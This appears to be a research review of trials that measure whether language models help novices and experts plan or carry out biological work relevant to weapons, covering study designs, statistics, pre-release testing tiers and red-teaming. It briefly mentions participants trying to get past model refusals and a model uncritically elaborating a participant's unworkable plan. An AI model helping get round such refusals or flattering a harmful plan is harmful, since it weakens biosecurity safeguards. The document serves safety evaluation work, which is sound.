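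OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, and the graders did not know who had used the model.

GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant. It had tested each measure separately for each task and group, and it required stronger evidence from each test because there were so many. This is a normal precaution, because at the usual 5% level about one in 20 tests of a useless chatbot would show a significant effect by chance. OpenAI noted that the difference would have been significant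 if it had tested only total accuracy.

The company called the result "at most a mild uplift" and warned that its statistical methods were better at preventing false alarms than at catching real dangers. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could have detected only very large effects.

The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but OpenAI had given them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or technical error, compared with 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get past the refusals. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI therefore drew no strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

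### Beginners with the models of 2025

In a trial published in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave beginners several leading models to use together, and up to 13 hours for the longest task. One group of ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with the models and working with only the internet. A second group of 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did longer tasks on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned each person in this group to work with or without the models.

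Six of the eight sets of tasks contained written questions, including SecureBio's tests of virology, molecular biology and human pathogens. The other two were SecureBio's ABC-Bench computer tasks and a long virology task in several parts. The table gives average scores for four tests.

| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
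| DNA design, from ABC-Bench | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

Beginners with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology task, where the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method, so participants had to understand a source instead of finding one. That probably removed much of the advantage of having a model.

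In Zhang and colleagues' trial, accuracy after statistical adjustment was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% among beginners with models, which is about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% for the group with models, so most of that group's answers would be wrong even at the top of the range.

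The scores are low partly because some tests were marked strictly. For example, a question might list five possible reasons for a flat loaf and give credit only for picking exactly the right ones. Someone who judges four of the five correctly would score nothing, and someone who guesses would be right about 3% of the time. The control group's 5.1% in virology may therefore be little better than guessing, and the group with models, which scored 27.7%, may have given many more answers that were nearly right. When the researchers counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, the group with models again did better.

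#### Why the models often did better alone

On most of the tests that allowed the comparison, the best model alone outscored beginners who could use models. On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology, beginners with models scored 42.2% and could have done better by copying the answers of the best model, which scored 60.5%.

But they had no easy way of knowing that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure how to interpret differences between models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A beginner who doubts a correct answer but doesn't know enough to check it can easily change it to a wrong one. Deferring works well on a test where the models are usually better than the person, but it would work badly wherever the models are confidently wrong.

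Participants also overestimated how well they had done. When they said they were 100% confident, people with models averaged about 45% accuracy and people without them about 35%, so the models made people's confidence slightly more accurate.

The clearest case of beginners improving on a model's work was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many academic subjects. Beginners with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But this is weak evidence, because the researchers stopped collecting answers early after some participants found questions from the test posted online in full. There were also only 18 questions, with one participant for each.

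#### Size and choice of tasks

The trial collected many answers from few people. The ten people in the first group worked through about 200 questions, so a few unusually able or careless people could have affected many of the results. Comparing each person's work with and without the models reduces this problem, but it doesn't make ten people representative of beginners in general. In the second group, about 15 people did each task, only seven or eight of them with the models. Some participants in both groups had tested language models or worked on writing prompts before, unlike most beginners.

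The tasks limit what the trial can show about misuse. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post written with AI help, argues that only the long virology task was plainly relevant to misuse, and that it produced the least clear result. The first claim is too strong, because the designers of ABC-Bench withheld one of its prompts over the risk of misuse. But neither group scored at all on the task with that prompt, and the large gains came from tasks less closely related to an attack.

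The blog's criticism is stronger when applied to the trial's claim about safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards barely hinder misuse. But many of the questions were so ordinary that a model had no reason to refuse them. The researchers also looked for complaints in participants' written comments, and someone who met a refusal may not have mentioned it. The percentage is also hard to interpret. It and the related figures correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some people once for each set of tasks they did.

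Even so, the main effect is large and appears on most of the tests, and the bottom of the interval is well above 1. The trial is good evidence that 2025 models helped beginners answer hard biology questions, but much weaker evidence about how close those beginners were to causing harm.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has included trials with people in its testing before release. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six. It doesn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial, presumably because that trial involved an older model.

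In the Anthropic trial on the list, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the alternative people can reach most easily. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in Anthropic's trials was one reason the company applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

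In later trials, biologists with PhDs had to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. In the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, 10 people had the model and 11 had only the internet. The group with the model did 1.97 times as well.

In 2026, Anthropic published a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in that model's system card. The 28 biologists in the trial each had 16 hours of working time. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 had a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview. The total is sometimes given as 33, which includes five attempts by Mythos Preview working as an agent without a biologist.

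Graders marked the protocols out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. In one published summary, participants averaged 0.64 of the available marks with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet. In another, the control group's average is 0.27. The average score with the model was therefore about 1.7 times the control group's using the first figure, or 2.4 times using the second. Anthropic describes the advantage as significant.

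The number of critical failures better indicates how usable the protocols were. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, and those written with Opus 4.6 had 6.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one in each group had two critical failures. Mythos Preview, the newer model, seems to have improved the typical protocol more than the best one, although groups of 10 and 12 are too small to be sure.

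Comparisons between trials are even less certain. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the later group with Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The extra day may have helped, or the earlier group may have included better biologists.

The five agent attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with the same model. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with beginners, but these biologists had PhDs. Their knowledge did not clearly improve on what the model could do with software tools and no human help. For someone who wants to misuse a model, being able to write a protocol may therefore matter less than having access to a model that will write one.

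Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to develop a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. It would have considered the result notable if graders had judged even one plan both substantially improved by the model and likely to work, but no plan met both criteria. The graders also noticed that the model sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it, which may make a bad idea more convincing.

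This second trial had no control group, so it couldn't measure uplift as the protocol trial did. The graders had to judge from the finished plan how much the model had contributed. The trial was better suited to testing whether anyone could produce a plan that experts would find alarming. A control group matters less for that, because a plan that would fail is reassuring whether or not the model helped.

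For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The lower threshold is therefore no longer in dispute, and the difficult decision is now about the higher one, which concerns experts. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an external review, recommends that Anthropic scale up its evaluations with people, which have used groups of about ten, and work with others on new tests for the higher threshold.

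### AISI's odds ratio

AISI found in a study of virology protocols that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with an internet-only control group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio of 4.7 means "almost five times more likely" only if hardly anyone succeeds without a model.

To turn the odds ratio into a success rate, one needs to know how often the control group succeeded. If p is the control group's success rate and R is the odds ratio, the success rate with a model is

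R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

If 10% of the control group succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would imply that about 34% of people with a model succeeded, because (4.7 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 4.7 × 0.1) = 0.47 / 1.37. They would be 3.4 times as likely to succeed as the control group. If 40% of the control group succeeded, the same odds ratio would imply a success rate of about 76% with a model, which is 1.9 times as high.

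The control rates in this table are illustrations, not AISI's results.

| Illustrative control rate | Rate with a model | Range from the interval | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3% to 7% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 24% to 47% | 3.4 |
| 40% | 76% | 65% to 84% | 1.9 |

These would be very different findings. In the first row, more than 95% of people with a model still fail. In the last row, most people with a model succeed, but so do many with only the internet, which would suggest that the task was never much of an obstacle. The middle row might worry a government most, because success goes from unusual to fairly common.

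The AI Security Institute reports the odds ratio in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* without giving either group's success rate, so readers can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth. That passage also leaves out the number of participants, how the Institute assigned them to groups, how long they had and which models they used.

If AISI reported a 95% interval and simply compared the share of feasible protocols in two groups, it would have needed at least about 250 protocols to get an interval this narrow. There may have been fewer participants, since some may have written more than one protocol. Under these assumptions, AISI's estimate of the average effect is much more precise than any Anthropic could get from its groups of six to 12.

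The result also depends on what counts as feasible. AISI presumably applied a standard similar to the one in its long-form tasks, under which a feasible protocol may still be quite likely to fail. By then, models could write feasible protocols on their own, so a participant might have succeeded by asking for one and submitting it with few changes. That would still be uplift, because the participant couldn't have written the protocol without the model. But the trial would then measure participants' willingness to accept the model's work more than their understanding of it.

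### From a written plan to action

If people write much better plans with a model, the model has made some knowledge easier to get. That matters if a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to get online than it had expected, but noted that biological attacks were still rare. It concluded that the main obstacles were more likely to be access to a laboratory and practical expertise. A model that improves people's plans may leave those obstacles in place.

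Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect protocol in its virology trial would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. Much of the gap is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A bread recipe can say "knead until smooth", but a beginner has to handle a lot of dough before knowing what that feels like.

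Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse, which may create a false sense of security. They use past cases to argue that language models can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. If they are right, a good written plan brings a person closer to carrying it out than Anthropic's caution suggests. But past cases are better evidence that a determined person can succeed than of how often such people fail.

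Written trials can also make people look more capable than they are. OpenAI found that answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer and include more relevant details, and suspected that people with only the internet sometimes found a detail but didn't write it down. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average. A grader can give marks for a detail that the participant copied and would not know how to use.

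Written trials can also make people look less capable than they are. A critical failure in one of Anthropic's protocols is an error that guarantees failure if someone follows the protocol exactly as written. But people can correct some errors as they work. A baker whose yeast doesn't foam, for example, can ask a chatbot what went wrong and start again with cooler water. A written trial ends before the practical work begins, so it captures neither the mistakes people would make by hand nor the corrections they would make with a model's help. Active Site's trial, in which beginners did the laboratory work themselves, found a much less clear advantage from AI help than these written trials did.

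## Trials in which beginners work in a laboratory

Evaluators turned to laboratory trials because written ones leave out the practical side of biology. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory suggest that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. They use "real uplift" to mean that an AI system has made a beginner competent at a complex practical task, not just better informed about it. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic describes its trials of written plans as imperfect proxies and explains that it wanted large-scale evidence from an actual laboratory.

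Laboratory trials also produce results that are harder to dispute, because a machine can count living cells, whereas a grader in a written trial has to judge whether a protocol would work.

### Safe tasks that resemble the feared ones

Laboratory trials also depend on proxy tasks, and the Los Alamos researchers list what a good one needs. Above all, it must use nothing hazardous, and no likely mistake should create anything hazardous. It should be hard enough that almost nobody finishes it without AI, because AI can't raise the success rate much if most of the control group succeeds. It should resemble something the attacker in the risk model would do. It should have separate parts, so that someone who fails one can still try the next. Success should depend on a measurement instead of an observer's opinion.

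Their own pilot used a routine exercise in which bacteria make proinsulin, a harmless protein that the body turns into insulin. Active Site, which ran the largest trial of this kind, modelled building a virus as five separate tasks. It used unrelated, low-risk materials for each task, so the finished pieces did not combine into anything. The virus that participants made cannot reproduce by itself. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the plans, and safety officers supervised the laboratory throughout.

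Splitting the work into separate tasks makes the trial safer but less realistic, because participants never had to obtain their own materials, set up a laboratory or carry one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, warn that their results describe separate skills and do not show that a beginner could complete a whole project alone.

### Two small pilots

The Los Alamos researchers recruited ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five used only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could restart once.

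| Result | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The groups differ by only two people in the first row and by one in the other rows, so the tripled success rate in the first row is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. The last row is the strictest measure. One person in each group completed every step but produced a sample in which the test detected no proinsulin.

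Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt. This let the researchers watch people attempt as many stages as possible, but it may have raised the success rate in both groups. The researchers concluded that the task was probably too easy to reveal much uplift, though the experts' help makes that conclusion uncertain.

The pilot was more useful for showing how people and models work together. While designing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, and volunteers repeatedly got instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. ChatGPT o1, which the researchers used in the final version, seemed to avoid this mistake, but some volunteers said its answers were so long that reading them slowed their work.

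Anthropic's 2024 pilot was smaller still. Eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. It took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. But the protocols were so easy that the trial could hardly have detected uplift, and it revealed little about how beginners would manage harder work.

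Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger trial, run by Active Site, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, also helped fund it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over its design.

### How Active Site ran its trial

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in total.

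None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. This made them more similar than a random group of adults to the people described in the companies' lower capability thresholds, who have a basic technical background.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included things they did not need. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety filters were off.

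Hong and colleagues took unusual care to keep their own expectations from affecting the result. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers. Participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists who measured their samples did not. Two coordinators, who took no part in the measurements, collected the samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together.

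The researchers also preregistered the trial, which means they recorded in advance what they would measure. Without such a record, researchers can compare two groups in dozens of ways and report whichever comparison looks best. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the detailed statistical plan after it had started but before they knew who was in which group.

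The researchers made some changes. For example, after the trial ended, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. They still did not know which group each sample came from, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

### The main result

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

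That interval ranges from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. It is this wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the group with models had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been about 1.2, and the main finding would have been that models seemed to help slightly.

From pilot work, the researchers assumed that about 19% of the control group and 40% of the group with models would finish, and they calculated that 150 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size. Only 6.6% of the control group finished. At that rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

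The trial provides good evidence against a very large effect. If models had enabled 40% of beginners to finish, about 31 of the 77 people with access to them should have finished, but only four did.

The Los Alamos researchers recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. But Active Site's trial shows that when almost nobody in either group finishes, a trial of ordinary size can detect only a very large effect.

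### Signs of a smaller benefit

The other results mostly favour the people with models, but they are not all equally strong evidence, because the researchers planned some comparisons in advance and added others later.

| Analysis | How it was planned | With models, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Main outcome | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| Cell culture, all participants | Secondary outcome | 68.8% against 55.3% |
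| Cell culture, regular attenders | Supporting analysis | 79.7% against 62.5% |
| Time to succeed at cell culture | Planned, but exploratory | About six days sooner |
| Progress through detailed steps | Exploratory | Ahead on 21 of 22 steps |
| Success at a typical task | Added afterwards | 1.42 times as likely |

Cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive, gave the clearest sign of a benefit. Among all 153 participants, counting dropouts as failures, people with models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed as people without them (P = 0.059). P is the probability that chance would produce a result at least this favourable if models made no difference. The result just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, those with models were 1.28 times as likely to succeed, which was statistically significant (P = 0.025).

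The analysis of all participants is more reliable. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who stay for eight weeks may differ between groups in ways that affect their success. In this trial, 13 people with models and 12 without them dropped out or missed too many sessions, so there is no obvious imbalance.

Both P values also come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which also allows for harm, would give a P value of about 0.05 for the regular attenders. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If the models were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result looking significant would be almost one in five. The cell culture result is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

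People with AI models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, by 3 to 14 percentage points, and a slightly lower rate in DNA assembly. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the tasks to combine this evidence. It accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people, and uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. This reduces the influence of chance when few people succeed at any one task.

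The combined estimate is that people with AI models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, if the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range. The probability of any benefit at all is 85.5%. If 20% of beginners succeeded at a task without AI, for example, a ratio of 1.42 would imply that about 28% succeeded with it. (The main result's confidence interval also ends at 2.62, but that is a coincidence.)

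The researchers also recorded how far people got before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models than of those without reached the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17, but the pattern is the same. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets a good start will tend to stay ahead. The researchers' analysis accounts for the order of the steps and gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

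That kind of progress could matter, because a person who gets further in eight weeks might finish in 12. But the trial stopped at eight weeks, so it didn't test this, and a mistake in a late step can ruin the work done in all the earlier ones.

### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that the median forecast was that 27% of participants with models, about 21 people, would finish all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

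The group consisted of 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The superforecasters came closest. Their median forecasts were 16% with models and 8% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Their forecasts imply only a modest benefit from AI, so their main mistake was to overestimate how many beginners would succeed at all. After years of practice, they may have forgotten how hard the skills were to learn. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

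Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters' median estimate rose to 0.7% when they were asked to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. They thus treated laboratory trials as relevant to the risk of an outbreak, but expected a fivefold uplift in a trial to raise that risk less than fivefold.

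The median forecast was that 7% of participants with access to models would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. These forecasts were close to the 2025 result, and the forecasters made them before SecureBio and RAND investigated why participants with access to models had failed.

### Why high test scores did not carry over

Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants could use o3 from the first day, but models gave them no clear advantage on the main outcome. By contrast, beginners in Zhang and colleagues' trial did much better on written tests when they had models.

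One explanation is that experts write the tests' questions, while beginners ask vaguer ones and are less likely to notice a wrong answer.

A similar result in medicine supports this. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), language models working alone identified the relevant medical condition in 94.9% of test cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models were older than those of 2026, but the large difference shows that users can fail to benefit from much of what a model can do.

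Participants in Active Site's trial may also have used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models at all. 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a dish of cells might have helped a model identify a problem. Hong and colleagues found no reliable connection between how much people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture. This result is hard to interpret, because people may ask for help more often when their work is going badly.

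Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had models came to think the models were helping less, while those without models increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, possibly because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

Models may do poorly in a trial because their users lack practice rather than because the models lack ability. One of the trial's senior authors makes this point in a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Beginners may take months to learn how to use a new model well, and other companies may take months to build useful tools around it. A trial that starts soon after a model's release would miss both. The author still concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores.

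### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a SecureBio and RAND analysis published on 6 November 2026, that the models' own mistakes caused part of the failure. Some people instead took the trial as confirmation that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse.

The researchers reconstructed what participants did from the trial's records, their conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a decision that participants had to make on a computer before starting the physical part of the DNA task. They chose it because a model with enough information should have been able to give the right answer, and because the notebooks showed what each participant decided.

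Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Of those 56, 12 (about 21%) completed the task, which suggests that most of the other 44 failed at the physical work.

But many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

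Suppose bakers have to choose a flour from an unlabelled shelf, and most of their loaves come out flat. If half of the bakers used a flour that can't rise, their loaves would be flat however well they kneaded, so an observer couldn't judge their kneading from those loaves.

The reanalysis shows that the original figures overstated how often people who made the right choices failed at the bench. But their 41% success rate is probably too high an estimate for everyone else, because the people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and so more likely to succeed at the physical work. Even in this group, 17 of 29 failed. The counts cover only people who had AI models, so they don't show whether people with only the internet chose any better.

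A wrong choice is also not necessarily the model's fault, since the participant may have ignored good advice or described the problem badly. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the conversations that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, and reported that people with models first requested materials sooner than the control group but asked for the right ones at a similar rate.

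Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better. If all 60 people had made the right choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate for one task, since it assumes that everyone would follow the advice and be as capable as the people who chose correctly in 2025. It still suggests that the original result may be a poor guide to what beginners could do with newer models.

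#### How much of a barrier is practical skill?

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, compares the laboratory trial with Zhang and colleagues' written trial. It concludes that AI is removing the intellectual obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The reanalysis blurs this distinction, because some of the failures in the laboratory came from a lack of knowledge. Better models could therefore raise success rates in the laboratory even without improving beginners' manual skills.

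In a separate SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. In their view, a beginner can learn the basic manual techniques in weeks, while the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They say that treating these skills as one barrier makes it look harder to overcome than it is.

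Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within many people's reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biology. But most of these people had teachers to correct their mistakes. Their success shows that the skills can be learned, which few people deny, but it doesn't show that someone could learn them alone with a chatbot.

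Active Site's control group is better evidence, because its members had no teacher. More than half of them succeeded at cell culture, which many people had expected to be difficult without a mentor. Anthropic's small pilot gave similar evidence. But on each of the other core tasks, fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded, even with a fully equipped laboratory and two months to practise.

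The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. A lack of practical skill stopped many participants, but this barrier was weaker in some tasks than experts had assumed, and the models' mistakes made it look stronger in others. SecureBio's argument is most convincing as a warning against relying on beginners' inexperience for protection. The trial does not show that beginners will keep failing once models stop giving them wrong advice.

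### AISI's laboratory studies

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has run its own laboratory studies and describes their results more positively. It wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM", and that those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed.

AISI's statement that some beginners succeeded at hard tasks with access to an LLM doesn't establish uplift. The passage mentions no control group and gives no success rates, number of participants or description of the tasks. In Active Site's trial, some beginners succeeded at hard tasks with a model, but so did some without one.

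The link between using the model more and succeeding may exist because the model's advice helped, or because the most determined people both asked more questions and worked harder. People who got further also had more steps to ask about. Active Site found no reliable link of this kind, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

AISI may have good evidence that it hasn't published. It said in the same report that it aimed to release more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory, but by early December 2026 it does not appear to have published a fuller account of these studies. There also appears to be no published trial in which beginners did laboratory work with 2026 models, so the newest direct evidence comes from the summer of 2025.

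### Trials that age while they run

Developers released four new leading models during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory, including the two that participants received partway through. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then some of the models tested had successors.

The sessions were only a small part of the work. According to METR, the trial needed four people working full-time for more than a year, including time to design and test the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. It cost $1.9 million, compared with the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a leading written biology test, and its estimate of $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test. METR argues that a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another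 model in the same trial would add relatively little.

A 2025 model's failure to help beginners is weak evidence about later models, especially when researchers have traced some of that failure to mistakes that newer models no longer make. Clear help would have been stronger evidence, since a more capable model in 2026 would probably help beginners too. The control group's results stay useful longer because they show how far beginners get with the internet alone. METR considers that baseline one of the trial's main contributions because experts had disagreed about it so much.

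The Los Alamos researchers don't think it is practical to run a laboratory trial for every new model. They would run a few large trials, identify exactly where AI helps, and build automated tests of those steps for later models. METR's post proposes something similar, with laboratory trials about every six months to check whether the automated tests still predict how people perform in the laboratory. It also suggests a trial could run continuously for a time, with new participants joining as new models come out.

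Under either plan, a developer would sometimes release a model before anyone knew the results of the next trial. According to METR's post, this is acceptable only if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't tighten safeguards this way, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

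## Testing a model in the weeks before release

A trial like Active Site's takes more than a year to organise and run, but outside testers may have a new model for only a few days. SecureBio, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. With so little time, testers have to decide which tests to run on every model and which to save for models that look worrying.

Testers also have to decide which models to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models that it expected to match or beat the best existing ones. One way to predict this is to use scaling laws, which describe how models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. AISI admitted that this approach could miss some risky models. For example, a fairly small model might be unusually good at biology.

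### Three tiers of tests

In October 2024, AISI published a plan for testing in tiers. AISI would start with quick automated tests and move to slower ones only if the results were surprising or worrying. These tiers are stages of testing, unlike OpenAI's Tier 2 and Tier 3, which are levels of model ability.

| AISI's tier | What triggers it | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | A new model to test | Automated tests in many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
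| 2, standard | Tier 1 suggests that the model beats the previous best in an area of concern | Elicitation tailored to the model, some expert red-teaming, close study of particular successes and failures | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | A large jump in ability, or worrying results in Tier 2 | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes a human uplift study | Several weeks |

Suppose the best existing chatbot gets 60% on a quiz about bread and a new one gets 75%. That would trigger Tier 2, in which testers try better prompts, read the new chatbot's wrong answers, and ask a baker to question it. If the baker found that it could diagnose a failed loaf as well as another baker, testers would move to Tier 3 and might ask beginners to bake with its help.

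If "several weeks" means at least three, running all three tiers in sequence would take at least five weeks. Even five weeks is little time for a study with people. Testers might complete a written trial if they had already recruited the participants, but the sessions in Active Site's laboratory trial alone took eight weeks. AISI described the tiers as a pilot approach and an ideal it was working towards, so it may not have followed them for every model since.

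AISI left open how well results from a lower tier predict results from a higher one. If they are good predictors, AISI can safely skip some expensive tests. But a Tier 1 test might produce a false negative, finding nothing worrying in a model that Tier 3 would have shown to be dangerous. A test might also be so easy that models do well on it long before their abilities become worrying.

A false negative is a more serious error than a false positive. If an easy test gives a false positive, AISI spends a week or two on Tier 2 and learns that the model is less capable than it seemed. After a false negative, testing stops, and nobody discovers the mistake unless someone runs the slower tests anyway.

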